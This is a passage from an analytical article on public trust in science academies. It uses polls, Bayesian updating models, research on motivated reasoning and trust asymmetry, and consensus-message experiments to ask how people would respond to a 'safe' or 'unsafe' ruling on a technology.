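People also answer more strongly when a question names a disputed subject. When asked whether scientists give the public unbiased conclusions about their area of inquiry, 12% strongly agreed and 5% strongly disagreed. When the question was about COVID-19 vaccines, 25% strongly agreed and 12% strongly disagreed, while the share in the middle fell from 24% to 13%. Naming climate change had a similar effect. The article does not break these answers down by party, but they suggest that people would divide more strongly over a particular ruling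 than they do over general questions about scientists.

People agree much more about how scientists should behave. Asked what matters when they decide whether to believe a finding, 84% said it was important that the scientists disclose their funders, and 92% that they be open to changing their minds based on new evidence. These answers may not reflect what actually sways people, and few respondents would tell a pollster that funding doesn't matter. Disclosure could also reduce trust if a committee had taken money from an AI company or an unpopular administration. Openness to new evidence would be hard to show if a law treated the academy's ruling as final. Lupia and colleagues want scientists to admit the limits of their data and correct errors publicly, so that they deserve whatever confidence they get, rather than try to raise trust for its own sake.

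### How people might judge an unfamiliar body

Someone hearing of the National Academy of Sciences for the first time would have to judge it by its name, by who seems to run it, and by who is praising or attacking it. The word "Sciences" should attract some of the goodwill people feel towards scientists, but "National" makes a private body sound like part of the government. If people take it for a federal agency, their trust in it may depend on who is president.

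Trust in the federal health agencies changed sharply after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, in charge of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W25 Confidence by Political Leaning for Aug 2025 & Sept 2024* (2025) gives the share of each group confident that the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provide trustworthy health information. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

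| Agency | Democrats, Sept 2024 | Democrats, Aug 2025 | Republicans, Sept 2024 | Republicans, Aug 2025 | Gap in points, Sept 2024 | Gap in points, Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 93 | 70 | 50 | 58 | 43 | 12 |
| FDA | 87 | 65 | 57 | 61 | 30 | 4 |
| NIH | 92 | 69 | 54 | 56 | 38 | 13 |

The partisan gap narrowed mainly because Democrats lost confidence. Before that, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) had found between 87% and 94% of Democrats confident in these agencies in every survey from April 2021 to September 2024. Republicans gained far less confidence than Democrats lost, and the share of Republicans who were "very confident" in each agency was 7% both before and after the change of government.

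By spring 2026, Republicans trusted the CDC's recommendations more than Democrats did. In a poll of 2,205 adults by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard's school of public health, trust in the recommendations had fallen within a year from 92% to 34% among Democrats and risen from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance*. The drop among Democrats is much larger than the one Annenberg found, probably because this poll asked about the CDC's recommendations. In December 2025, the CDC had stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, which gave Democrats who opposed that change a specific reason to say they didn't trust its recommendations.

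Trust in these agencies therefore seems to depend partly on who controls them, but if that were the whole explanation, Republicans should have gained about as much confidence as Democrats lost. Democrats were also reacting to what the new leaders did. In June 2025, for example, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The new leaders and their policies arrived together, so the polls can't be used to separate their effects. The polls do rule out a general loss of faith in medicine. In August 2026, 87% of adults trusted their own doctor or other health provider, almost the same as in September 2024, while trust in the three agencies was still at 59% to 61% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

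No president appoints an academy's leaders or committees, so it cannot change hands after an election as the CDC did. That can help an academy keep public trust only if people know about it, and many doubt that official bodies are independent at all. *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, from the health policy research organization KFF, cites a poll in which 63% of adults, including majorities in both parties, lacked confidence that health agencies act without interference from outside interests. KFF also warns that steps that raise trust in one group may lower it in another.

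### The charge that the National Academies lean left

Some critics of the National Academies say that the institution has already taken a side. Their best-documented example is a statement of 30 June 2023, in which the presidents of the three academies defended affirmative action after the Supreme Court ruled against race-based college admissions. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in a letter to Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences. *PNAS publishes an opinion piece* (2024), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the letter at length, and its author sides with Pinker.

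Pinker argued that racial preferences in admissions are a moral and political question on which the academy has no special authority, and that support for them comes almost entirely from the left. He said the statement also blamed racial inequities on discrimination alone, without mentioning causes such as poverty or school quality. Finally, he argued that people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or evolution know about as much science as people who accept it, but are further to the right. He said an academy that sounds left-wing on admissions therefore gives them a reason to dismiss what it says about the climate.

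McNutt defended the statement in a private reply. She had also written, with the university president Michael Crow, that scientists should explain the moral and public values of the knowledge they produce. The biologist Ford Doolittle answered them in the academy's journal in 2024. He wrote that he shares their values but fears that people with other values will dismiss honest research if scientists mix values into it.

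Pinker's prediction is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it on the academy. The 2023 statement came from three presidents, whereas a ruling would come from a committee after outside review. Most voters would not know the difference, and the two processes are not completely separate, since the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves each committee's provisional members.

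The *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence*, which the National Academy of Sciences' Council adopted in October 2024, covers all of the institution's work and requires "all decisions, analyses, advice, and presentations of information" to rest on facts, evidence and impartial analysis. In it, the academy promises to bring together experts with differing views, to keep sponsors and donors from exerting undue influence, and to disclose more about funding and about participants' outside ties. 84% of the public told Annenberg they want such disclosure.

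The policy is less helpful on the specific complaint, because it does not mention politics or say when the academies' presidents may comment on questions of value. "Differing views" might mean only professional disagreements, so a conservative who thinks the committees are full of liberals gets no commitment to change that. Read literally, the demand for impartial analysis would make another statement like the one on affirmative action hard to justify, but the policy does not say this explicitly.

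McNutt went further a few weeks later in an editorial for the journal Science, "Science is neither red nor blue". She feared that science had "fallen victim to the same political divisiveness" as the rest of American society (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2024). She noted that the academy dates from the Civil War and has served governments of both parties. She also said that scientists must examine their own part in making science politically contentious (McNutt, 2024). She had not conceded this in 2020, when she defended an academy statement about Trump's handling of the pandemic as a request to keep politics out of science (Common Dreams, 2020).

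Criticism of the National Academies has continued. In *Parents Group Finds Independent Scientists Are Liberal Activists*, Bates (2026) writes in the conservative magazine The Federalist that they push "radical political agendas into classrooms". The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. accuses them of "stealth advocacy" in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (2026). Others complain that the academy is too timid. Scientific American's *Strong Scientific Leaders Must Speak Out against the Trump Administration's Science Denial* calls on it to denounce the administration's policies, which would reinforce Bates's belief that the National Academies promote a political agenda.

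In August 2026, the National Academies announced a review of whether their procedures had been objective enough, after Trump had threatened their federal funding over a climate chapter in a manual for judges. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that the review will not reconsider climate science itself. Supporters could see the review as the kind of self-correction that Lupia and colleagues recommend, while critics could see it as an admission of fault or a surrender. Annenberg asked its question about the academy five months before Trump's threat, when many Republicans had probably never heard a leader of their party attack it by name.

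## How trust and prior belief decide what a ruling changes

Surveys count the people who trust scientists, but they can't show how far a ruling would move anyone's beliefs. That depends on what a person already thought about the technology, and on how closely they expect the academy's verdicts to match the facts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, combines the two. For a listener who hears a "safe" ruling, the rule is

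odds after = odds before × P("safe" ruling | safe) / P("safe" ruling | unsafe)

The odds are the probability that the technology is safe divided by the probability that it isn't. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the listener thinks a "safe" verdict is if the technology is safe than if it isn't. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's belief in safety, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

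A listener who puts the chance that a technology is safe at 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. This listener trusts the academy and expects it to say "safe" 90% of the time if the technology is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a "safe" ruling raises the odds to 3.86 and the probability to 0.79. An "unsafe" ruling has a ratio of 0.10/0.90 and lowers the probability to 0.05.

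The table repeats the calculation for other listeners who also start at 0.30. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Listener's view of the academy | Chance of "safe" ruling if safe | Chance of "safe" ruling if unsafe | Belief in safety after "safe" | Belief in safety after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Distrusts it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Thinks industry has captured it | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | (cannot happen) |
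| Suspects a strong lean towards "safe" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Suspects a strong lean towards "unsafe" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The distrustful listener thinks the academy does little better than guess, and barely changes their beliefs whatever it says. The listener who thinks industry has captured the academy expects it to say "safe" regardless of the facts, so a "safe" ruling doesn't change their beliefs at all. An "unsafe" ruling would force that listener to rethink whether industry has captured the academy.

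A person who suspects that the academy leans strongly toward one side, but isn't completely controlled by it, responds to only one of the two possible verdicts. Someone who thinks the academy favors industry dismisses "safe" but takes "unsafe" at least as seriously as a person who trusts the academy does, because the academy would be ruling against its own inclination. Someone who thinks it always wants more regulation responds to "safe" instead.

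People who doubt an academy's competence expect mistakes in both directions and discount its verdict either way, whereas people who doubt its motives discount only the verdict they think it prefers. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2023) starts from a model in which these two kinds of trust separately affect how people respond to advice about risk. Doubts about motives are probably more common, judging by Annenberg's 2023 survey.

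### How people can hear the same ruling and end up further apart

The trusting and distrustful listeners agree before the ruling. They are 45 points apart after a ruling of "safe" and 21 points apart after a ruling of "unsafe". At least one of them is wrong about how reliable the academy is, but both reasoned correctly from what they believed.

A ruling can move people further apart even if they trust the academy equally. If one person thinks the probability that something is safe is 0.05 and another thinks it is 0.30, and both expect the academy to be right nine times out of ten, a ruling that it is safe raises their estimates to 0.32 and 0.79. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 47.

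In these examples, everyone whose belief changes moves in the same direction. In what psychologists call belief polarization, people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes surer of their own view. Many psychologists have treated this as irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that they are right in simple cases. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and differ only in their prior beliefs, they have the same likelihood ratio, so the evidence must move both in the same direction. But if another factor also affects the evidence, and they disagree about that factor, the same evidence can rationally move them in opposite directions.

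For an academy, the other factor might be pressure from industry. Suppose a listener believes that companies pressure academies mainly when the companies have something to hide. That listener might put the chance of a "safe" ruling at 0.5 if the technology is safe and 0.6 if it is dangerous. Hearing "safe" would then lower their estimate of the probability that the technology is safe from 0.30 to 0.26, while the trusting listener's estimate rose to 0.79.

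Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret a well-known 1979 experiment. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups came away surer of their original view, which the researchers blamed on biased processing of the evidence. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter, Alice, who puts the probability that the death penalty deters crime at 0.80 but thinks most experts probably disagree with her. She also thinks that when experts are wrong, their bias makes any one study no better than a coin toss. With the probabilities they assign her, reading both studies raises Alice's estimate from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob, an opponent with the opposite views, lowers his from 0.20 to 0.12. Jern and colleagues claim only that the data can't rule out that the real participants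 thought this way.

They also discuss a 1991 study by Scott Plous that is closer to the case of an academy, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power all read the same description of a real breakdown that was safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, perhaps because the safeguards had worked, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. An academy report that described near misses could divide its readers in the same way.

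Jern and colleagues then tested whether people follow Bayes' rule when it calls for polarization. They gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle about four invented diseases in two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one from the opposite class, so a careful reasoner would dismiss the rare diagnosis and become more certain. Among participants reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the classes. In a condition where Bayes' rule called for less certainty, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of controls.

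Many participants still got the puzzle wrong. Without the reminder, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues claim only "qualified support" for their account. Participants also had no political stake in the invented diseases, so the experiment shows that some people can reason this way, but it doesn't show that partisans do.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that models of this type leave out predictable changes in belief. A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The trusting listener, for example, expects a "safe" ruling with probability 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1, or 0.34. The average of the two possible later beliefs is then 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, or 0.30, which is the listener's starting belief. Dorst's blog post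 *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* calls this the martingale property and points out that real people often violate it. Someone who spends time among committed partisans can usually foresee which way their own views will drift. Dorst thinks such drift can be rational, but accepting this means giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

His objection matters less for a single ruling, because listeners don't know in advance what the academy will say. It would matter a great deal if a party's supporters could predict that they would fear the technology more after any ruling.

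### Motivated reasoning and why it is hard to detect

The main rival to the Bayesian account is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want instead of the one the evidence best supports. They may want a conclusion because their friends or their party hold it, or because they would lose money if it were false. According to psychologists, they seek out agreeable information, judge it by whether it fits the desired conclusion, and search harder for flaws in whatever contradicts that conclusion. An investor in a product might go through a report line by line if it calls the product unsafe, but read only the headline if it calls the product safe.

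James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in a 2019 review of research on climate opinion that motivated reasoning is hard to tell apart from an honest search for accuracy. People who want the right answer but disagree about which sources are credible will reject different evidence, and so will people who are defending their side. Most studies record which evidence people reject but not their motives, so the results fit both explanations.

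Updating by Bayes' rule can look much like motivated reasoning. Suppose a listener puts the chance of safety at 0.30 and thinks the academy is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, or unreliable, meaning right only half the time. After an "unsafe" ruling, the listener's belief that the academy is reliable rises from 0.50 to 0.57. After a "safe" ruling, it falls to 0.40. For a listener who starts at 0.70, "safe" raises it to 0.57 and "unsafe" lowers it to 0.40. Neither listener wants a particular answer, but each thinks better of the academy when it agrees with them, much as anyone would doubt a thermometer that showed 30°C in a snowstorm. Dan Kahan's finding that people are readier to call a scientist an expert when they share the scientist's conclusion fits both Bayesian updating and motivated reasoning.

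Even Lord and his co-authors accepted that people may reasonably find fault with a study that contradicts what they have good grounds to believe. They objected to people then using the evidence that survived their criticism to become surer still. Yet in the medical puzzle, Bayes' rule required participants to become surer in this way.

*Rational Irrationality* applies the same approach to climate change. It fits Bayesian networks (diagrams of how beliefs depend on one another) to experimental data and uses them to identify what contributes to polarization. A good fit shows that people could have reached their views by sound reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that they started from the conclusion.

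Stricter rules on conflicts of interest might win over some of the people who reject an academy's rulings because they honestly doubt its independence. But people who reject the rulings because they dislike the conclusions will probably find another reason to object after the rules change. An experiment could help separate these two reasons by changing people's motives while keeping the source the same, for instance by paying participants for accurate judgments.

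### Whether people believe bad news more readily

The trust asymmetry hypothesis holds that people believe news of danger more readily than news of safety, and that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. The examples so far have instead treated "safe" and "unsafe" as equally persuasive messages.

The best-known evidence for the claim about trust comes from psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). Participants read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Slovic's article reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers, but Eiser and White's *A Psychological Approach to Understanding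 how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006) reanalyzed all the responses. On a scale from −7 to +7, participants rated bad news as lowering their trust by an average of 4.73 and good news as raising it by 3.07.

Slovic's explanation was partly that bad news consists of definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often the absence of incidents. A day of safe operation at a plant goes unreported. The choice of items may also have exaggerated the asymmetry, because the bad ones included drunk employees and falsified records, and it is hard to think of equally dramatic good news.

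The claim about belief matters more for an academy, since "unsafe" is bad news about a technology, not the academy. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, tested this claim in three studies of health risks. People trusted research more when it found a risk than when it found little risk, however credible the source. Their confidence in the results increased with the size of the reported risk. They also had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in tests that found it harmless.

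The bias extends beyond research on product safety. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) presented each of ten facts both as a hazard and as a benefit, with the two versions equally true. The 202 American volunteers rated the hazard versions more believable, at 4.74 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale. The effect is real but not large. Fessler and his co-authors explain it by noting that ignoring a true warning can kill, while heeding a false one usually wastes only some effort. Evolution may therefore have made people believe warnings too readily, much as engineers set smoke detectors to go off too often.

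But many people already distrust food additives and nuclear power, so participants may have believed the warnings because they expected them to be true. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) tested this explanation in two experiments. In the first, 235 people judged messages about food additives. The researchers separated the direction of a finding from its strength, because "we found a danger" is a more definite result than "we found nothing". People still trusted the warnings more, but only those who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring messages. The second experiment, with 252 people, included a vitamin, which most people like. Participants had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing attitude, and reassuring messages changed their view of the risk more than warnings did.

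The asymmetry in trust can also reverse. In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, participants read six good and six bad news items set in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, and good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. The result might differ in the United States today because Republicans have come to view the pharmaceutical industry more negatively.

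The Bayesian listener who was unsure of the academy would produce these results, since that listener also raised their opinion of a source that confirmed what they expected. The results fit motivated reasoning equally well.

But prior attitudes don't explain all of the asymmetry. Eiser and White also sorted news about nuclear plants into single events, such as an accident, and continuing policies, such as careful staff training. They used Slovic's items first and then new ones. The figures show the average size of the change in trust, whether up or down.

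| Study | Good event | Bad event | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.68 |

With the new items, a bad event changed trust nearly twice as much as a good one, but good and bad policies changed it by the same amount. The pattern also appeared for the pharmaceutical industry, so dislike of nuclear power can't fully explain it. An academy trying to reassure people might therefore do better to describe safeguards that apply every day than a single successful test.

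Other research also finds that bad news and prior belief both matter. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news affected trust more than good news did. How much weight people gave to each depended on what they already believed, according to *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

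Bad information may outweigh good information more when people learn from experience than when they read. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 Chinese students play games in which they could take a sure payment or risk trusting a partner to share a larger sum fairly. When players learned from a round of play that the partner was selfish, their willingness to take the risk fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale. Learning that the partner was fair raised it by 0.40. The difference was only just statistically significant. When players read descriptions instead, good and bad information had similar-sized effects. Most people would read or hear about an academy's ruling, so the asymmetry might be weak at first and grow if they later lived through an accident.

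Even a real disaster may change fewer minds than people expect when they say that trust is easily lost. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and contacted them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's attitudes before the accident still predicted their later attitudes well.

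Most research on trust and risk relies on surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, as Siegrist (2021) notes in the review *Trust and Risk Perception*. The experiments provide more, but they concern additives, invented incidents and small sums of money. On that evidence, prior attitudes account for much of the asymmetry, and a smaller bias towards bad news probably remains, mostly for specific incidents.

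### What this predicts for "safe" and "unsafe" rulings

White and colleagues' explanation implies that if most people already think a technology is dangerous, they should find an "unsafe" ruling more credible than a "safe" one, and that the reverse should hold for a technology that people like. If people who expected a technology to be safe still found "unsafe" more believable, the explanation would be wrong, and the result would point to a general bias towards bad news.

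People who expect danger find a "safe" verdict less credible, but it could still change their minds more than an "unsafe" verdict, which mostly tells them what they already think. In the simple Bayesian model, the trusting listener moves 49 points after "safe" and 25 after "unsafe". An experiment could test this by randomly assigning a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict to people who trust the academy and expect danger. If "unsafe" moved them further, either the model would be wrong or people would think "unsafe" verdicts more reliable than "safe" ones.

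A "safe" ruling should also divide the parties more than an "unsafe" one. Suppose that the 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans who have confidence in scientists responded like the trusting listener, and everyone else like the distrustful one. Starting from the same belief, the parties would end up 11 points apart after "safe" and 5 points apart after "unsafe". Confidence in scientists is a rough substitute for trust in an academy, and the sizes of these gaps depend on invented likelihoods. If people had started out putting the chance of safety at 0.70, "unsafe" would divide the parties more. The whole prediction would fail if people who said beforehand that they trusted the academy changed their beliefs no more than people who said they didn't.

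People who suspect the academy of industry influence should ignore a "safe" ruling and respond strongly to an "unsafe" one, while people who suspect it of favoring regulation should do the opposite. If both groups discounted both rulings equally, their distrust would not really be about which way the academy is biased, and evidence of its independence would be less likely to persuade them to trust it.

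A group that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect both possible verdicts from an academy to make it more afraid of a technology. If an experiment found a group that became more afraid after either verdict, motivated reasoning would be a much stronger explanation. The comparison group would need to know that the academy was studying the question, because news of an inquiry might itself be alarming.

People who believe a "safe" ruling might still support a ban. The trusting listener still sees about a one-in-five chance of danger after hearing it. If allowing a dangerous technology would be ten times as bad as banning a safe one, a ban makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. For the chance to fall below that threshold, the listener would have to think the academy was right about 96% of the time, not 90%. Support for a ban should therefore fall less than belief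 in danger does, at least among people who think an accident would be far worse than a lost benefit. If it fell just as much among them, they would not be weighing the harms this way.

Later events can also discredit a "safe" ruling more easily than an "unsafe" one. One serious accident would count against a "safe" ruling, but if an "unsafe" ruling led to a ban, the ban would prevent the experience that might show the academy was wrong. Slovic's results suggest that the academy would lose more trust after the accident than it had gained over years of safe operation. Surveys taken before and after such an accident could refute this by showing that the loss was no larger than the earlier gain.

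## Experiments that tell people what scientists have concluded

Few experiments have tested how people respond to a ruling by a science academy, but in dozens of others, researchers have told people what most scientists think and then measured whether they came to agree. They call such a statement a consensus message. The best-known is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Some researchers think these messages persuade supporters of every party, while others think people's political and cultural loyalties determine which scientists they listen to.

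### Judging experts by their conclusions

In 2011, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, published the best-known experiment supporting the second view in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. About 1,500 American adults first answered questions about their values. Kahan's team was most interested in hierarchical individualists, who respect traditional authority and dislike interference with markets, and egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective responsibility.

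Participants then imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book about a disputed risk, and judged whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The books were about climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Kahan's team invented the authors and gave each one a doctorate from an elite university, a professorship at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an excerpt in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which the same author called it low.

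When the climate author said that the danger was established, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he said that the evidence was still unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. The two groups also disagreed about whether the authors writing on nuclear waste and handguns were experts, depending on the position each author took.

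Academy membership therefore did little to convince readers of a scientist's expertise when they disliked his conclusion. A report from the academy itself might be more convincing, since readers can dismiss one member by supposing that the others disagree with him, but can't as easily dismiss the academy's own report that way. The experiment also measured only how readers judged the author's expertise, not whether the excerpt changed their minds about the risk. Its result is compatible with honest Bayesian updating.

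Kahan's team also asked what most expert scientists believe. Egalitarian communitarians mostly said that experts agree the planet is warming, while hierarchical individualists mostly said that experts are divided or reject the idea. On nuclear waste and handguns, each group also tended to think that experts agreed with it. The team compared these answers with the National Academies' reports on the three topics and found that neither group was consistently more accurate about what the reports said. The researchers think people form a biased view of expert opinion because they remember the experts they agree with and don't count the rest as experts.

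### How far a consensus message changes beliefs

People who misjudge how many scientists agree can be told the correct figure. Rode et al. (2021) explain that most people don't examine the evidence on climate change themselves and instead judge its strength by how much scientists agree. According to the gateway belief model, which builds on this idea, a consensus message first corrects people's estimate of how many scientists agree. In the model, the new estimate then changes what they believe and how much they worry, and these changes raise support for action.

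In the largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a team led by Bojana Većkalov ran an experiment with 10,527 people. Telling people that climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change had a big effect on misperceptions of that agreement, reducing them by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). The message raised belief in climate change and worry about it only slightly, and did not directly raise support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

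*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis led by Aart van Stekelenburg, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, reading one message about the scientific consensus raised people's perception of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific finding by 0.12.

To see what these averages mean, suppose that half the public accepts a finding, half thinks scientists agree on it, and views on each question follow a bell curve. A consensus message might then raise the share who think scientists agree to 71%, a shift of 0.55 standard deviations, but raise acceptance of the finding to only about 55%, a shift of 0.12. If just half the public heard the message, acceptance would rise to about 52%.

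Some of the effect on perceived agreement is probably just memory. A person who has read that 97% of climate scientists agree can repeat the figure when asked, without believing it. Memory doesn't explain the effect on belief as easily, but participants can sometimes guess what answer the researchers hope for, most easily when they answer the same questions before and after the message.

The meta-analysis found very similar effects for climate change and for genetically modified food, where the message is that the food is safe. Under the trust asymmetry hypothesis, the reassuring message should have a weaker effect. The comparison is loose because the two topics differ in many ways besides whether the message is reassuring, but it provides no evidence that people ignore scientists who tell them a technology is safe.

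Whether researchers find that consensus messages increase support for policies depends on how they calculate the effect. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that the messages do increase support, because the small changes in people's beliefs and emotions together predict support for public action. This is an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying the message's effect on belief by the strength of the link between belief and policy support. Experimenters assign the message at random but not the belief, so part of that link may exist only because people who like climate policy are more willing to believe in climate change. Comparing policy support between people who saw the message and people who didn't avoids this problem, but requires very large samples to detect a small effect.

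### An experiment with the National Academies' report on modified crops

One experiment came close to testing an academy's ruling. It used the National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, which found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks, and assigned 485 of them to read one of five short texts. These were:

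- a summary of the National Academies' finding
- a letter in which more than 100 Nobel laureates defended modified crops
- a statement by more than 300 European scientists and scholars that no consensus on safety exists
- a summary of an article accusing the National Academies' committee of conflicts of interest
- a history of baseball, for comparison

Of the people who read the National Academies' summary, 95% understood it to mean that the crops are safe. Readers also rated it as more typical of scientific opinion than the European statement, by about half a point on a six-point scale. But they were no less concerned about modified food than people who had read about baseball, and they did not think that more scientists considered it safe. The texts that disputed the consensus didn't raise concern. How often participants bought food labelled as free of modified ingredients predicted their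 concern far better than anything they read, with a correlation of 0.53.

The researchers took this as evidence against consensus messages, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion about concern. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is

√(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14 standard deviations

This experiment would probably have missed the effect of the National Academies' summary even if the summary had worked as well as a typical consensus message. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, about 2.8 times its standard error, but the average effect on belief in the meta-analysis was 0.12. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would take about 1,090 people per group.

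Its result on perceived agreement is more informative. People who read about baseball estimated that 60% of scientists in the field considered modified crops as safe as other crops, with a standard deviation of 24 points. A typical effect of 0.55 standard deviations would have raised the average by about 13 points. The experiment should have been able to detect a rise that large but did not find one, probably because the National Academies' summary did not say what percentage of scientists agreed. People who hear what a committee concluded don't necessarily infer that scientists outside the committee think the same. An academy that wanted the public to know whether researchers agree about superintelligence would probably have to survey them and publish the figure.

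Readers considered the National Academies' text and the Nobel laureates' text almost equally typical of scientific opinion, although most of the laureates had no expertise in crop science. The Academies committee's long review of the evidence therefore seems not to have helped its text. But the texts differed in wording as well as source, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the academy's name. Isolating it would require giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author.

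Many participants were not convinced that they should defer to scientists. They averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) when asked whether people should update their views to match the scientific consensus. They also said, on average, that about 62% of scientists have to agree for there to be a consensus. A message that raises someone's estimate of agreement from 67% to 97% may therefore only give a more exact number to a person who already thought there was a consensus.

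Explaining the idea of consensus first may help. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes another study led by van Stekelenburg, in which people learned what scientific consensus means and were then told what most scientists had concluded. This corrected misconceptions about the safety of genetically modified food but worked less well on climate change. In the United States, opinion differs a great deal by ideology on climate change but hardly at all on modified food.

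### When someone attacks the science

In most of these experiments, nobody disputes the scientists' conclusions, but Toby Bolsen and James Druckman have added an attack on them. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen 2018) defines politicization as stressing the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a consensus. A critic of an academy's ruling could do this without saying anything false.

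Their 2015 study asked 2,484 people about either fracking, which releases oil and gas by fracturing rock, or carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in energy technology. Some participants read scientific information about the technology, and others read a politicized version of it. Some of the second group also saw a warning beforehand or a correction afterwards. The table shows average support for the technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

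| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicized information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Warning, then politicized information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicized information, then correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The politicized version reduced support to well below the level among people who had read nothing. A warning beforehand prevented most of this drop. A correction afterwards only returned support to about what it would have been without any information, though it worked better when the researchers also encouraged people to form an accurate opinion.

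The order of these results is more believable than the size of the effects, which are suspiciously large. Scientific information raised support for fracking by about 2.7 standard deviations, more than 20 times the average effect of a consensus message on belief. Few people can have held firm views about nanotubes, which might explain a large effect for that technology, but fracking was already controversial.

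Bolsen and Druckman's climate change experiment, run in July 2014 and published in 2018, produced smaller effects and a less encouraging result for warnings. The participants were 924 Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party. The researchers grouped them by party and by their score on 11 factual questions about politics and energy. The table shows how much each set of messages changed the belief that humans are the main cause of climate change, compared with people in the same group who saw no message.

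| Group | Consensus statement | Attack, then statement | Warning, attack, then statement | Attack, statement, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable Democrats | +0.47 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
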